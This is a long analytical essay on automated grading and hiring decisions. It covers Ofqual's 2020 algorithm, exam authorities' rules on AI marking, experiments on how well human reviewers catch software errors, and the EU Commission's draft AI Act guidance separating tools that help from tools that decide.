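Suppose a school had 20 history students, and that from 2017 to 2019, 10% of its history students had got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If the 20 students had similar GCSE results to those earlier students, the top two in the ranking got an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. Even if the teachers had predicted five As, the third-ranked student got a B because of the earlier students' results.

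Ofqual made an exception for small classes, where the statistics were unreliable. It used the teachers' predictions for classes of about five or fewer and gave those predictions some weight in classes of up to about fifteen.

Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Outstanding students at schools with poor past results were most at risk of being marked down. Private schools did well, partly because they teach more small classes, where the model kept teachers' generous predictions. The proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which have large classes.

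Universities had made offers that depended on these grades, and some students lost their places that morning. They protested outside the Department for Education, and lawyers prepared challenges. Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme two days before the English results. Ofqual published rules for appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August it dropped the model, and students received their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

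Students objected mostly to Ofqual's rule for setting grades, which judged them by their school's past. Many people blamed the algorithm, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called it "mutant", but clerks could have followed the same steps by hand and reached the same grades. The model would have given that school two As in history even if five students had deserved them. As with the absent owner's guess in Huq's screensaver example, the truth could not have changed the answer. Ofqual had no better evidence, since nobody had sat an exam.

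Automation was still partly to blame, because it let a single office set hundreds of thousands of grades at once, and no one who knew a student could point out that the student was an exception. Ofqual maintained that the grades were not automated decisions, because teachers had supplied the rankings and exam board staff were involved. But those people could not change what was in dispute, the number of As a class would receive.

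The episode is therefore weak evidence against letting a program mark exam scripts, and stronger evidence against software that places students by prediction, for example by using their school's record to decide who enters an advanced course. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas predict students' later grades better than experts do, which is a reason to use them when a prediction is necessary. But a model can predict a school's average results accurately and still be badly wrong about its best student. In 2020, such a student could not prove the model wrong because there was no exam to sit.

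### What exam authorities allow

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that AI might introduce bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency into the results. The requirement for human judgement rests on the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which the awarding body Gateway Qualifications quotes in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

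The rule stayed the same in substance when Ofqual replaced the policy paper on 16 July 2026 with a version that puts more stress on innovation and growth. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same". Boards may use AI to check human marking, for example by flagging scripts where the program's mark differs widely from the examiner's. They may also let a computer mark alone if it only follows rules set by experts, because Ofqual does not count that as AI.

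Ofqual's ban seems closer to a high burden of proof than to a red line, although the definition of an assessor makes it look absolute. Ofqual describes its approach as precautionary and asks for more evidence, which would be pointless if no evidence could change the rule. Williamson supports the ban by arguing that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, which she takes to be thinking about another person's thinking. But she accepts that there are principled arguments for machine marking in high-stakes exams under the right conditions.

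The e-assessment industry would like Ofqual to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human markers tire and drift from the standard. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses and passed doubtful ones to people. That rate would be poor for one-word answers but better than most pairs of examiners manage on essays.

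Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. The engine learns from a sample of about 3,000 answers marked by people, then scores most of the rest alone. In 2024 the state planned to send about a quarter of answers to human scorers, including those where the engine had low confidence, and expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Parents can pay to have a person rescore a test, though few will do so unless the score surprises them. The state refunds the fee if the mark goes up.

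Australia's testing authority planned to use automated scoring for the writing test in NAPLAN, the national tests for schoolchildren, but education ministers rejected the plan around the start of 2018 after teachers' unions campaigned against it. The EU's AI Act will allow such systems but classify them as high-risk.

### Marking as a way of knowing a student

Even if a program marks accurately, many teachers have a reason to mark essays themselves, because reading them shows how students think. A teacher who reads 30 essays on *Macbeth* might find that eight students have misunderstood the same scene, that one has suddenly stopped trying, and that a quiet student thinks originally. A program can produce the same 30 marks and summarise common errors, but a teacher who reads the summary has not spent ten minutes with each student's thoughts. Students may also write differently when they know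 a person will read their work. Corsi and colleagues mention the risk that delegating assessment will undermine the relationship between students and universities, and Williamson fears that people who mark less will lose the ability to judge marking.

One reply is that teachers do not have the time this argument assumes. A government survey in 2019 found that teachers in England spent about six hours a week on marking, much of it late in the evening, when they learn little from the tenth student to misread a scene. Faster comments are also more useful, because students who get them the next morning can still rewrite the essay, but after three weeks they have usually moved on to another topic. If software saved four of those hours, a teacher could spend them talking to students, which is arguably a better way to know them. However, a school could instead give the teacher larger classes.

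Both arguments concern a teacher's own students, so they have little bearing on public exams. Regulators such as Ofqual are strictest about marking these exams, where there is no relationship between marker and student to protect, so their rules have to rest on accuracy, fairness and public trust. In the classroom, teachers usually decide for themselves when to use software. A teacher could reasonably mark the first essay of the year by hand and let software comment on drafts of the fifth.

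## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Most of the laws described earlier rely on a person to catch the mistakes software makes when it assesses workers or applicants, whereas exam boards in England may use software to check human examiners. Research gives only modest support for relying on human reviewers. Some approve almost everything, while others often overrule the software and make the decisions worse.

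### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). A teacher makes an error of commission by accepting a low machine mark for a plainly good essay, and an error of omission by overlooking a copied essay because the plagiarism checker did not flag it. Employers make errors of omission more likely when they send supervisors only the cases that the software has flagged, because nobody looks at the rest.

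Even a sceptical reviewer may lack the time to find a mistake. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule," Green told the Financial Times, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

Many reviewers also see only what the software shows them. A supervisor who has only a log showing forty idle minutes can check the arithmetic, but can't tell whether the worker stopped working or the scanner broke. Houston's school officials had the same difficulty with teachers' scores that they could not recalculate.

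Some reviewers can do little about a mistake they find, because only head office can stop a dismissal. Others have the power to overrule the software, but may have to answer for keeping a worker who then does badly. If they follow its advice, they can blame the software.

Something similar seems to happen in American courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants on bail before trial. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the advice may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes, which would have given them a reason to follow it whether or not they found it convincing.

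### How many minutes each case gets

In the earlier example, a retailer receives 5,000 applications and its software rejects 4,500 of them. If two recruiters each read applications for six hours a day over ten working days, they have 2 × 10 × 6 × 60 = 7,200 minutes in total.

| What the recruiters read | Minutes for each application they read |
| --- | --- |
| All 5,000 applications | 1.4 |
| Only the 500 that the software recommends | 14.4 |
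| Those 500 and a random 100 of the rejected ones | 12 |

If the recruiters read every application, they have 86 seconds for each. To spend ten minutes on each, the retailer would need 14 recruiters for the same two weeks. If the recruiters read only the recommended applications, they have plenty of time for each, but nobody reviews the 4,500 people who most need it.

A teacher who spends three hours approving machine marks for 120 essays of 1,000 words each has 90 seconds per essay. Reading one takes about four minutes, so the teacher cannot have read them all.

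Dismissals are much rarer than job applications. The Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 people for inefficiency in 13 months, or roughly one per working day. Reviewing each case for two hours would have taken about 600 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job over that period. An employer can plausibly say it has no time to review every application, but that claim is harder to believe for dismissals.

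### Three experiments with hiring decisions

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 Americans online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. This allowed about a minute for each serious candidate, which the researchers considered typical of real screening. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was unsuitable. Anyone who chose three qualified people therefore had to take two from one group and one from the other. The researchers looked at which group people favoured over 1,526 such choices.

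Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants favoured neither white nor non-white applicants. When a simulated AI recommended only white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white applicants about 90% of the time, and they favoured non-white applicants about as often when it recommended only them. When the AI's bias was milder, the researchers found no significant difference between its choices and the participants'. Even some participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them.

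The study's design partly explains this. Because the applicants were equally good, participants could follow the AI without picking a worse candidate, and nothing in a CV showed that the AI's advice was wrong. The bias was visible only as a pattern over many choices, and each participant made just four. But a recruiter who reviews applications one at a time is in much the same position, and may approve a hundred reasonable-looking recommendations without noticing that they all favour the same group.

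Professionals in a European experiment were much less willing to follow an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of those they chose had actually performed at tasks such as adding up numbers. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that it could lead them to discriminate.

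Participants followed the two AIs' advice at equally low rates. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Reviewers can therefore resist a biased system most of the time and still pass on some of its bias. Participants also had their own biases, since those in each country said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. In later interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The EU Policy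 Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Better software can also make reviewers less accurate. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. They judged the applicants' mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua compared their judgements with test results. Recruiters who knew they had a high-quality AI spent less time on each CV and were less accurate than those who knew they had a weaker one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was very good.

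Dell'Acqua explains the general result with a model in which careful reading always leads to the right answer but takes effort. Suppose a recruiter thinks the effort is worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the recruiter reads every CV and makes no mistakes. If it is right 92% of the time, the recruiter reads none and 8% of the decisions are wrong. A better AI leads to worse decisions until it is so accurate that reading is unnecessary. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they try hard, so the effect will usually be smaller in practice.

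### When a person and a machine do worse than the machine

The largest collections of experiments suggest that review helps most when the reviewer is better at the task than the software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

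The differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

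In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%, while people who saw the AI's answers reached 69%. In the same study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Someone who cannot recognise a fake review has no good way to tell when the AI is wrong about one, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

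The hotel figures can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the employer made decisions before. If managers had decided alone, accuracy would rise from 55% to 69% when they started using the software. If the employer already relied on the software alone, adding reviewers would lower accuracy from 73% to 69%. Supporters of the better-decision view would object to the reviewers in the second case, unless the reviewers offered a benefit that the accuracy figures don't measure.

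More recent AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

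Laboratory results may not apply to offices and schools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Participants spend an hour trying to spot fake reviews, whereas a supervisor may check the same software's output for years and learn where it goes wrong, or stop paying attention.

### Overrides in American courts

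Evidence from real decisions comes mostly from bail hearings, where researchers can compare what the algorithm recommended, what the judge decided and what the defendant did next. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges who received a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The review also mentions several studies from 2025 that found frequent overrides.

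Judges who often override an algorithm are exercising their own judgment, but they may not be correcting its mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) examined bail decisions in one American city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The study also found that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, so an average across judges can hide a few very good reviewers.

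Random overrides add many mistakes when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses 30 at random. On average, the reviewer corrects 3 mistakes and adds 27, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 34. If all mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer improves the results only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

In dismissals, the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. If a wrongful dismissal does nine times as much harm as keeping a worker who should have gone, a supervisor's vetoes break even when only one in ten is right. Supervisors may also know things about a worker that a judge cannot learn about a defendant in a short hearing. But they usually have less independence than a judge, so they may not veto every dismissal they would like to.

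### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot control the result may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She explains that a person who works with a complex automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the system and the people who built or manage it.

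One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later a headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but others had designed the control room, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

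Supervisors who approve dismissals can end up in the same position. Suppose a supervisor approves 40 dismissals in an afternoon based on the software's report, and a tribunal later finds six of them unlawful. The employer can point to the supervisor's signature and to a policy that gives supervisors full authority to refuse. The workers can blame the supervisor, while the people who set the quota and the supervisor's caseload avoid most of the criticism.

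Better records could reduce or increase this risk. Colorado's presumption about scores encourages employers to document that reviewers had enough time and authority. An honest record would show that the supervisor had six minutes for each case and never saw the maintenance log. But an employer could have supervisors tick a box confirming that they considered all the evidence, and later use the tick against them. It would be fairer to ask whether a competent person could have found the mistake with the time and information the employer provided.

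### What critics would do instead

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do this well.

1. Governments rely on human overseers to prevent harm from unreliable or controversial algorithms.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. Oversight rules therefore make such algorithms look acceptable without fixing what is wrong with them.

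He would put more of the burden on the institution by requiring an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a say in whether to approve the algorithm's use. The EU's Article 14 requires software that people can oversee, but nobody has to test beforehand whether a particular employer's recruiters catch the software's mistakes.

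Whether oversight rules legitimise bad software depends on what would happen without them. A rule does harm if it lets a city add a reviewer and keep using an unreliable scoring system it would otherwise abandon. But if the city would use the system anyway, even a weak reviewer may help a few people, such as someone the system has mistaken for another person with the same name. Green's argument is strongest for controversial systems, where officials need a safeguard they can point to.

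The labour lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, a paper with almost the same title as Huq's. He considers the purposes of Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would still involve people, before, after and above the "loop" in which the machine decides. At work, this could mean letting staff help choose the criteria beforehand, giving them ways to challenge the results afterwards, and having someone supervise the system as a whole.

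The experiments support him more clearly on accuracy than on dignity. Susienka wants someone to take responsibility for the decision in full awareness of its effects, and evidence that people are less accurate does not refute that view. A supervisor who spends an hour on a dismissal may have taken that responsibility even if she wrongly approves it, while one who approves 40 in an afternoon almost certainly has not, even if every dismissal was correct.

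Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if their employer tells them about a system shortly before installing it, so collective bargaining should cover its design and introduction. They would also make employers suspend harmful systems. Some harms do not appear in any single decision that a reviewer could overturn. For example, Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that links algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and conflict between work and family. A union could respond to such harms by bargaining for a lower work quota.

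A union could also negotiate how many cases a reviewer handles a day and protect supervisors who overrule the software. But bargaining does little for people outside the workforce. Job applicants have no union at the firm that rejects them, and staff may care more about their own quotas than about how the firm screens applicants. Similarly, a teachers' union may agree to marking software that saves its members time but that students have good reason to dislike.

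### Designs that make review more useful

Reviewers are more likely to help if they judge the case before they see the machine's answer. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants without recommendations chose evenly between racial groups. Recruiters who write down their own shortlist first would therefore probably start from a fairer one. They might still change it after seeing the machine's score, but the employer would know how often they did so and whom the changes favoured.

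This takes time, because the recruiter has to read the whole file. It could also make decisions worse if reviewers stick to a first impression that is less accurate than the software. It is most promising where reviewers are at least as good as the software, or where the employer suspects the software is biased.

A reviewer with independent evidence can be useful even if the software is better at most of the task. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though their 2024 analysis had found too few such experiments to be sure. Before a dismissal, the software could count parcels, and a supervisor could use evidence from outside the system, as California's SB 947 sometimes requires, to find out why the worker was slow. Finding the reason is easier to do well than judging whether the software's overall assessment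 seems right.

Explaining the software's output is a less certain remedy. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That may be because generative AI produces better explanations, or because the experiments with explanations differed in other ways.

An employer with many rejections to review can check a sample. The retailer's recruiters could read 100 of the 4,500 rejected applications and still have 12 minutes for each file, as the table shows. If the software had wrongly rejected one applicant in 20, the sample would contain about five such mistakes. But if it mishandled only people with long gaps in their employment, who made up 2% of those it rejected, the sample would contain about two of them, too few to reveal a pattern. The recruiters should therefore add applications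 from groups that the software might treat badly. When they find a pattern, they need to reopen the other rejections it affected. Otherwise, the review will help only future applicants.

Protecting reviewers' time also seems worthwhile. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and those who deliberated longer tended to produce fairer lists. These recruiters may have differed in other ways, so giving everyone more time might not have the same effect. Still, an employer could cap daily caseloads and stop judging reviewers by their speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling the software should not harm anyone's career, even where managers measure output.

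Employers need more than an override rate to tell whether human review works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also recording the reasons for overrides and the time spent on each review, and having someone examine individual cases, because a high correction rate may not mean good oversight. Complaint counts can also mislead, since people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences.

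The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases that the organisation knows the software got wrong, and exam boards already slip pre-marked answers into examiners' work. An employer could mix 20 invented applicants with wrong recommendations into a month's reviews. If recruiters approve 17 of the 20, the review is catching very few mistakes. The employer should also plant some correct recommendations, because recruiters who reject everything would catch all 20 mistakes.

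## Where the line between helping and deciding falls

Many of the legal duties described so far do not apply to software that only helps people decide, so companies have an incentive to say that theirs only helps. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 on high-risk systems contain the most detailed official attempt to separate helping from deciding, and include dozens of examples from schools and workplaces.

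Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes to the draft guidelines, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final text will not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

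### Four ways to qualify for an exemption

The AI Act lists hiring, grading and other sensitive uses as high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that plays only a minor part in them. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples.

- *A narrow procedural task.* Software may sort university applications into undergraduate and graduate ones, or spot duplicates. It loses the exemption if it scores the files or labels them "useful" and "less useful".
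- *Improving finished human work.* A manager settles an employee's promotion rating and writes the report, and software then tidies the language. The changes must not affect anyone's rights or position.
- *Detecting patterns in past decisions.* Software may point out that a teacher who has always given high marks for an assignment has suddenly given low ones for similar work. It may only compare, and a person must properly review the case before any mark changes.
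- *Preparing for an assessment.* Software may index or translate the files that someone will later assess. It may also supply general information, such as the rules that apply, but not a recommendation about a particular person.

Legislators allowed the exemption because systems like these typically do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Under the Act, this means they have no impact on the substance of the decision, and therefore none on its outcome. The Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly and with this purpose in mind. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

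"Influence" must mean more than affecting the result, because the Commission would exempt a tool that averages a student's marks for the year into a final grade. Suppose a student has 62 and 58 for two essays worth 30% each, and 70 for an exam worth 40%. The tool reports 0.3 × 62 + 0.3 × 58 + 0.4 × 70 = 64. Another tool reads the student's final paper and also proposes a mark of 64, but the Commission treats that tool as high-risk.

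The number is the same, and either tool could determine whether the student gets onto the next course. But the judgement behind the average came from the people who marked the essays and the exam, and the student can check the sum with a calculator. The grading tool makes a new judgement of its own. This is the same distinction that makes people relaxed about multiple-choice scanners and wary of machines that mark essays. (A program that does nothing but average may not be an "AI system" at all, in which case it needs no exemption.)

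No system qualifies if it profiles people. Estimating how reliable people are is profiling, but the European Commission explains that sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement.

At work, this rules out an exemption for most tools that assess people, including some that assess recruiters. The Commission would exempt software that looks for bias in a firm's past hiring decisions using anonymised records, but not a similar tool that also evaluated the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, because that tool profiles them.

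The software that flags odd patterns in a teacher's marking comes close to evaluating the teacher's performance at work, and it would be doing so if the school used the flags in an annual appraisal. In a similar example about officials who check claims for public benefits, the Commission specifies that the software must not evaluate staff. It does not specify this for teachers, but the final version should.

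### Why adding a human does not change the class

In many of the Commission's high-risk examples, a person makes the final decision. Teachers may override software that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for each new student, but the software is still high-risk. A tool that gives recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates" is also high-risk, even if they are free to ignore the list.

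This follows from the Act's focus on the software's purpose, but there is also a practical reason. Providers have to classify a system before they sell it, when they cannot know whether a customer's recruiters will study every recommendation or approve them all without checking. If a promise of human review were enough, every provider would make one, even though keeping it would be up to the customer.

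Human involvement can still be evidence that the software's task is minor. If a manager has already settled a promotion rating, it is easier to believe that the software only improves the wording. But a line in the manual telling customers to check the results is not such evidence, because it shows nothing about the task.

The European Commission also interprets "decisions" broadly in the Act's entry on managing workers. The term covers cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the software, as well as omissions. If software leaves an employee off the promotion list every year, the employer has made a decision about that employee each time, even if no manager considered and rejected them.

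Providers also cannot gain an exemption by dividing a system into harmless parts. If several parts work together to influence a decision about someone, the Commission judges them as a single system, even if each part would be exempt on its own. It applies the same principle to AI agents, which carry out a series of linked actions.

Suppose an agent copies the contents of incoming CVs into a database, sorts the degrees into standard categories, searches for people with ten years' experience and books interviews with the first 20. Copying, sorting and booking could each be exempt, and a search might be too. Together, these steps determine who gets an interview, so the agent is high-risk. An employer could build a similar system by linking tools from four different companies, none of which intended its product to select anyone. The employer might then become the provider, because it would have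 given the tools a new purpose.

### Pairs of similar tools

The table sets tools that the Commission would leave out of the high-risk class beside similar tools that it would include.

| Subject | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grades | Averages the marks a student already has | Proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade |
| Feedback | Corrects a student's pronunciation | Reports on each unit, with grades that the teacher uses at the end of the year |
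| Cheating | Checks homework for plagiarism | Monitors students during an exam |
| Job descriptions | Writes one from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Works out for itself which qualifications the job needs |
| Applicants' records | Confirms that a lawyer is on the official register | Turns records and online activity into a "low", "medium" or "high" risk rating |
| Jobseekers | Suggests vacancies to a jobseeker who uses the tool | Ranks jobseekers for an employment agency |
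| Attendance | Compiles a monthly report from the hours workers entered | Ranks workers for shifts partly by punctuality |
| Expiring contracts | Reminds a manager of the end date | Leads the employer not to renew the contract |

Some tools in the middle column, such as the one that averages marks, are exempt under Article 6(3). Others, such as the pronunciation tool, are not covered by the Act's list at all. The difference matters mainly to the provider, which must document and register an exemption.

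In several of these pairs, the classification depends on who receives the output. Software that compares a salesperson's results with the company average is not high-risk if only the salesperson sees the comparison, but it could become high-risk if the manager sees it too. This is sensible, because people can use or ignore advice about themselves, but who sees the output is easy to change. A manager who asks the sales team to bring their figures to the next meeting has made a private aid part of a performance review, even though the software hasn't changed.

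Tools that give students feedback can also go from helping to deciding. A teacher may start using a learning assistant to comment on practice work, then rely on its reports to settle final grades when other evidence is short at the end of the year. The Commission calls the assistant high-risk if its provider intends that use. If the provider doesn't, a regulator is unlikely to notice when a teacher starts grading with it.

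Two of the Commission's examples are hard to defend. In one, a proctor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to "confirm or deny" the suspicion. The system compares the student's typing and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and reports that they match. The Commission would exempt this system as one that improves finished human work. But a suspicion is hardly finished work, and the system's evaluation of the student's behaviour looks like profiling.

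If the same system monitored every student from the start of the test, it would be high-risk. Yet a student the proctor already suspects probably needs more protection than the others. Someone who is already suspicious is likely to welcome a report that confirms the suspicion, and less likely to look for an innocent explanation such as a broken keyboard.

The other doubtful example is software that detects plagiarism in homework and essays. The European Commission leaves this out because the Act's entry on cheating covers only "tests", which it takes to mean supervised ones. This is a fair reading of the Act's wording. But a university can expel a student for a plagiarised dissertation as well as for hidden notes in an exam, and the software's finding may be equally hard to disprove.

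### The 950 applications that nobody reads

An employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50, interviews eight people and hires one, but no person judges the other 950 applications.

Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk because it ranks applicants, and no exemption is available because it profiles them. The European Commission gives an almost identical example of a background-check tool whose "high risk" flags can exclude people before a caseworker opens their files. The Commission observes that human review is formally part of that process, but in practice the tool heavily influences who advances. The employer will have to meet the Act's duties for all 1,000 applicants, but these do not include reading every application.

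Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the employer needs an exception for the 950 applicants about whom the machine decided alone. A recruiter weighed the top 50, so the employer does not need an exception for them unless the recruiter simply followed the ranking.

The ranking placed 950 applicants below the top 50 because of something in their applications. That is a judgement of them, and the recruiter turned it into a rejection by stopping at 50. The employer could object that nobody rejected the 950, because the recruiter found enough good people and stopped reading, as a recruiter with a pile of paper might have done. But the order of a paper pile doesn't depend on what is in the applications. If the recruiter had drawn 50 at random, the other 950 people would have missed out by chance, without anyone judging them.

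The employer's strongest argument is probably the exception for contracts, but it would struggle to show that automatic sifting is necessary for only 1,000 applications. Reading them for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or 14 working days at six hours a day, which would be inconvenient but manageable for many employers. The change to Article 22 that the Commission proposed in 2025 would strengthen the employer's claim.

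California's SB 947 does not help the 950 applicants, because it covers only discipline and dismissal. Since nobody considered their applications, the state's privacy rules could let them opt out or appeal to a person if the employer is large enough. The rules exempt software that only assesses whether people can do the job, but that exemption would probably not cover a ranking that also predicts how long applicants will stay.

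In Colorado, once the new rules are in force, the presumption about scores would apply to everyone the recruiter saw in the ranking. The recruiter could probably rebut it for the top 50 with notes from reading and interviews. Nobody could rebut it for the other 950, because there is no evidence of independent review. Those 950 would be entitled to an explanation and could ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. If one in ten asked and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 16 hours in total, which is hard to call unreasonable.

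Two people who apply for the same job on the same day may therefore have different rights if someone carefully considered one of them and nobody considered the other. That seems right, since they were treated differently. It also means that anyone applying these laws has to ask whether the decision was automated for each applicant, not for the hiring process as a whole.

The AI Act and the GDPR could treat the software differently if it stopped ranking applicants and only checked whether each one held a licence that the job required by law. The AI Act's exemption would probably cover this check, as it covers the tool that looks up lawyers in a register. But the lawyer tool passes doubtful cases to a member of staff. If the licence check sent out rejections by itself, the GDPR could still treat each one as a decision made by machine alone, however simple the check.

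### A teacher who adopts a chatbot's marks

A teacher pastes 30 essays into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to mark each one out of 100 and copies the marks into the school's records. Unlike in the example of the applicants, a person handles every case, but may not have judged any of the essays.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes this one if the marks count towards a final grade, but not if they only help students to improve. When the use is listed, the European Commission determines who is responsible for it by looking at how the chatbot's provider describes the product.

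- *The provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude grading.* The Commission would regard grading as one of its intended purposes. The chatbot itself would then be high-risk, and the provider would have to meet the requirements. The school would have only the lighter duties of a deployer.
- *The provider clearly excludes grading everywhere it describes the product.* The teacher has then given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, and whoever is responsible for that may take on a provider's duties.
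- *The terms of service exclude grading, but the advertising shows a teacher marking essays.* The exclusion does not count, and the result is the same as if there were none.

This gives the makers of chatbots a strong reason to say clearly and often that grading is forbidden. Doing so takes them little effort, since they can't easily see what teachers do with the product, and it shifts responsibility to schools. If a school never approved the chatbot, it is also unclear whether the school or the teacher would be responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibility along the chain from developer to user, which may settle the point.

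Under the GDPR, a teacher who reads an essay and considers the chatbot's mark before agreeing with it has made the decision. Copying the mark without reading the essay does not count as human involvement, although the record looks the same in both cases.

Even then, Article 22 applies only if the mark has a legal or similarly significant effect. Suppose a chatbot gives 62 to an essay that deserved 74, an error of the size that Corsi and colleagues found for first-class work. If the essay is worth 20% of a course, the student loses 2.4 marks on the course (20% of 12). If the course is one of eight in the year, the student's average for the year falls by 0.3 of a mark. The effect of any single essay seems too small to be significant. But if every teacher used the chatbot for every piece of work and it always marked 12 too low, the student's average would fall by the full 12 marks.

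A court could consider the marks together, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber's matches. That would be easier if a university had adopted one grading system than if a dozen teachers had each privately started using a chatbot.

If Article 22 applies, the school would struggle to find an exception. A state school would normally need a law authorising the practice, and a teacher's private habit has no such basis.

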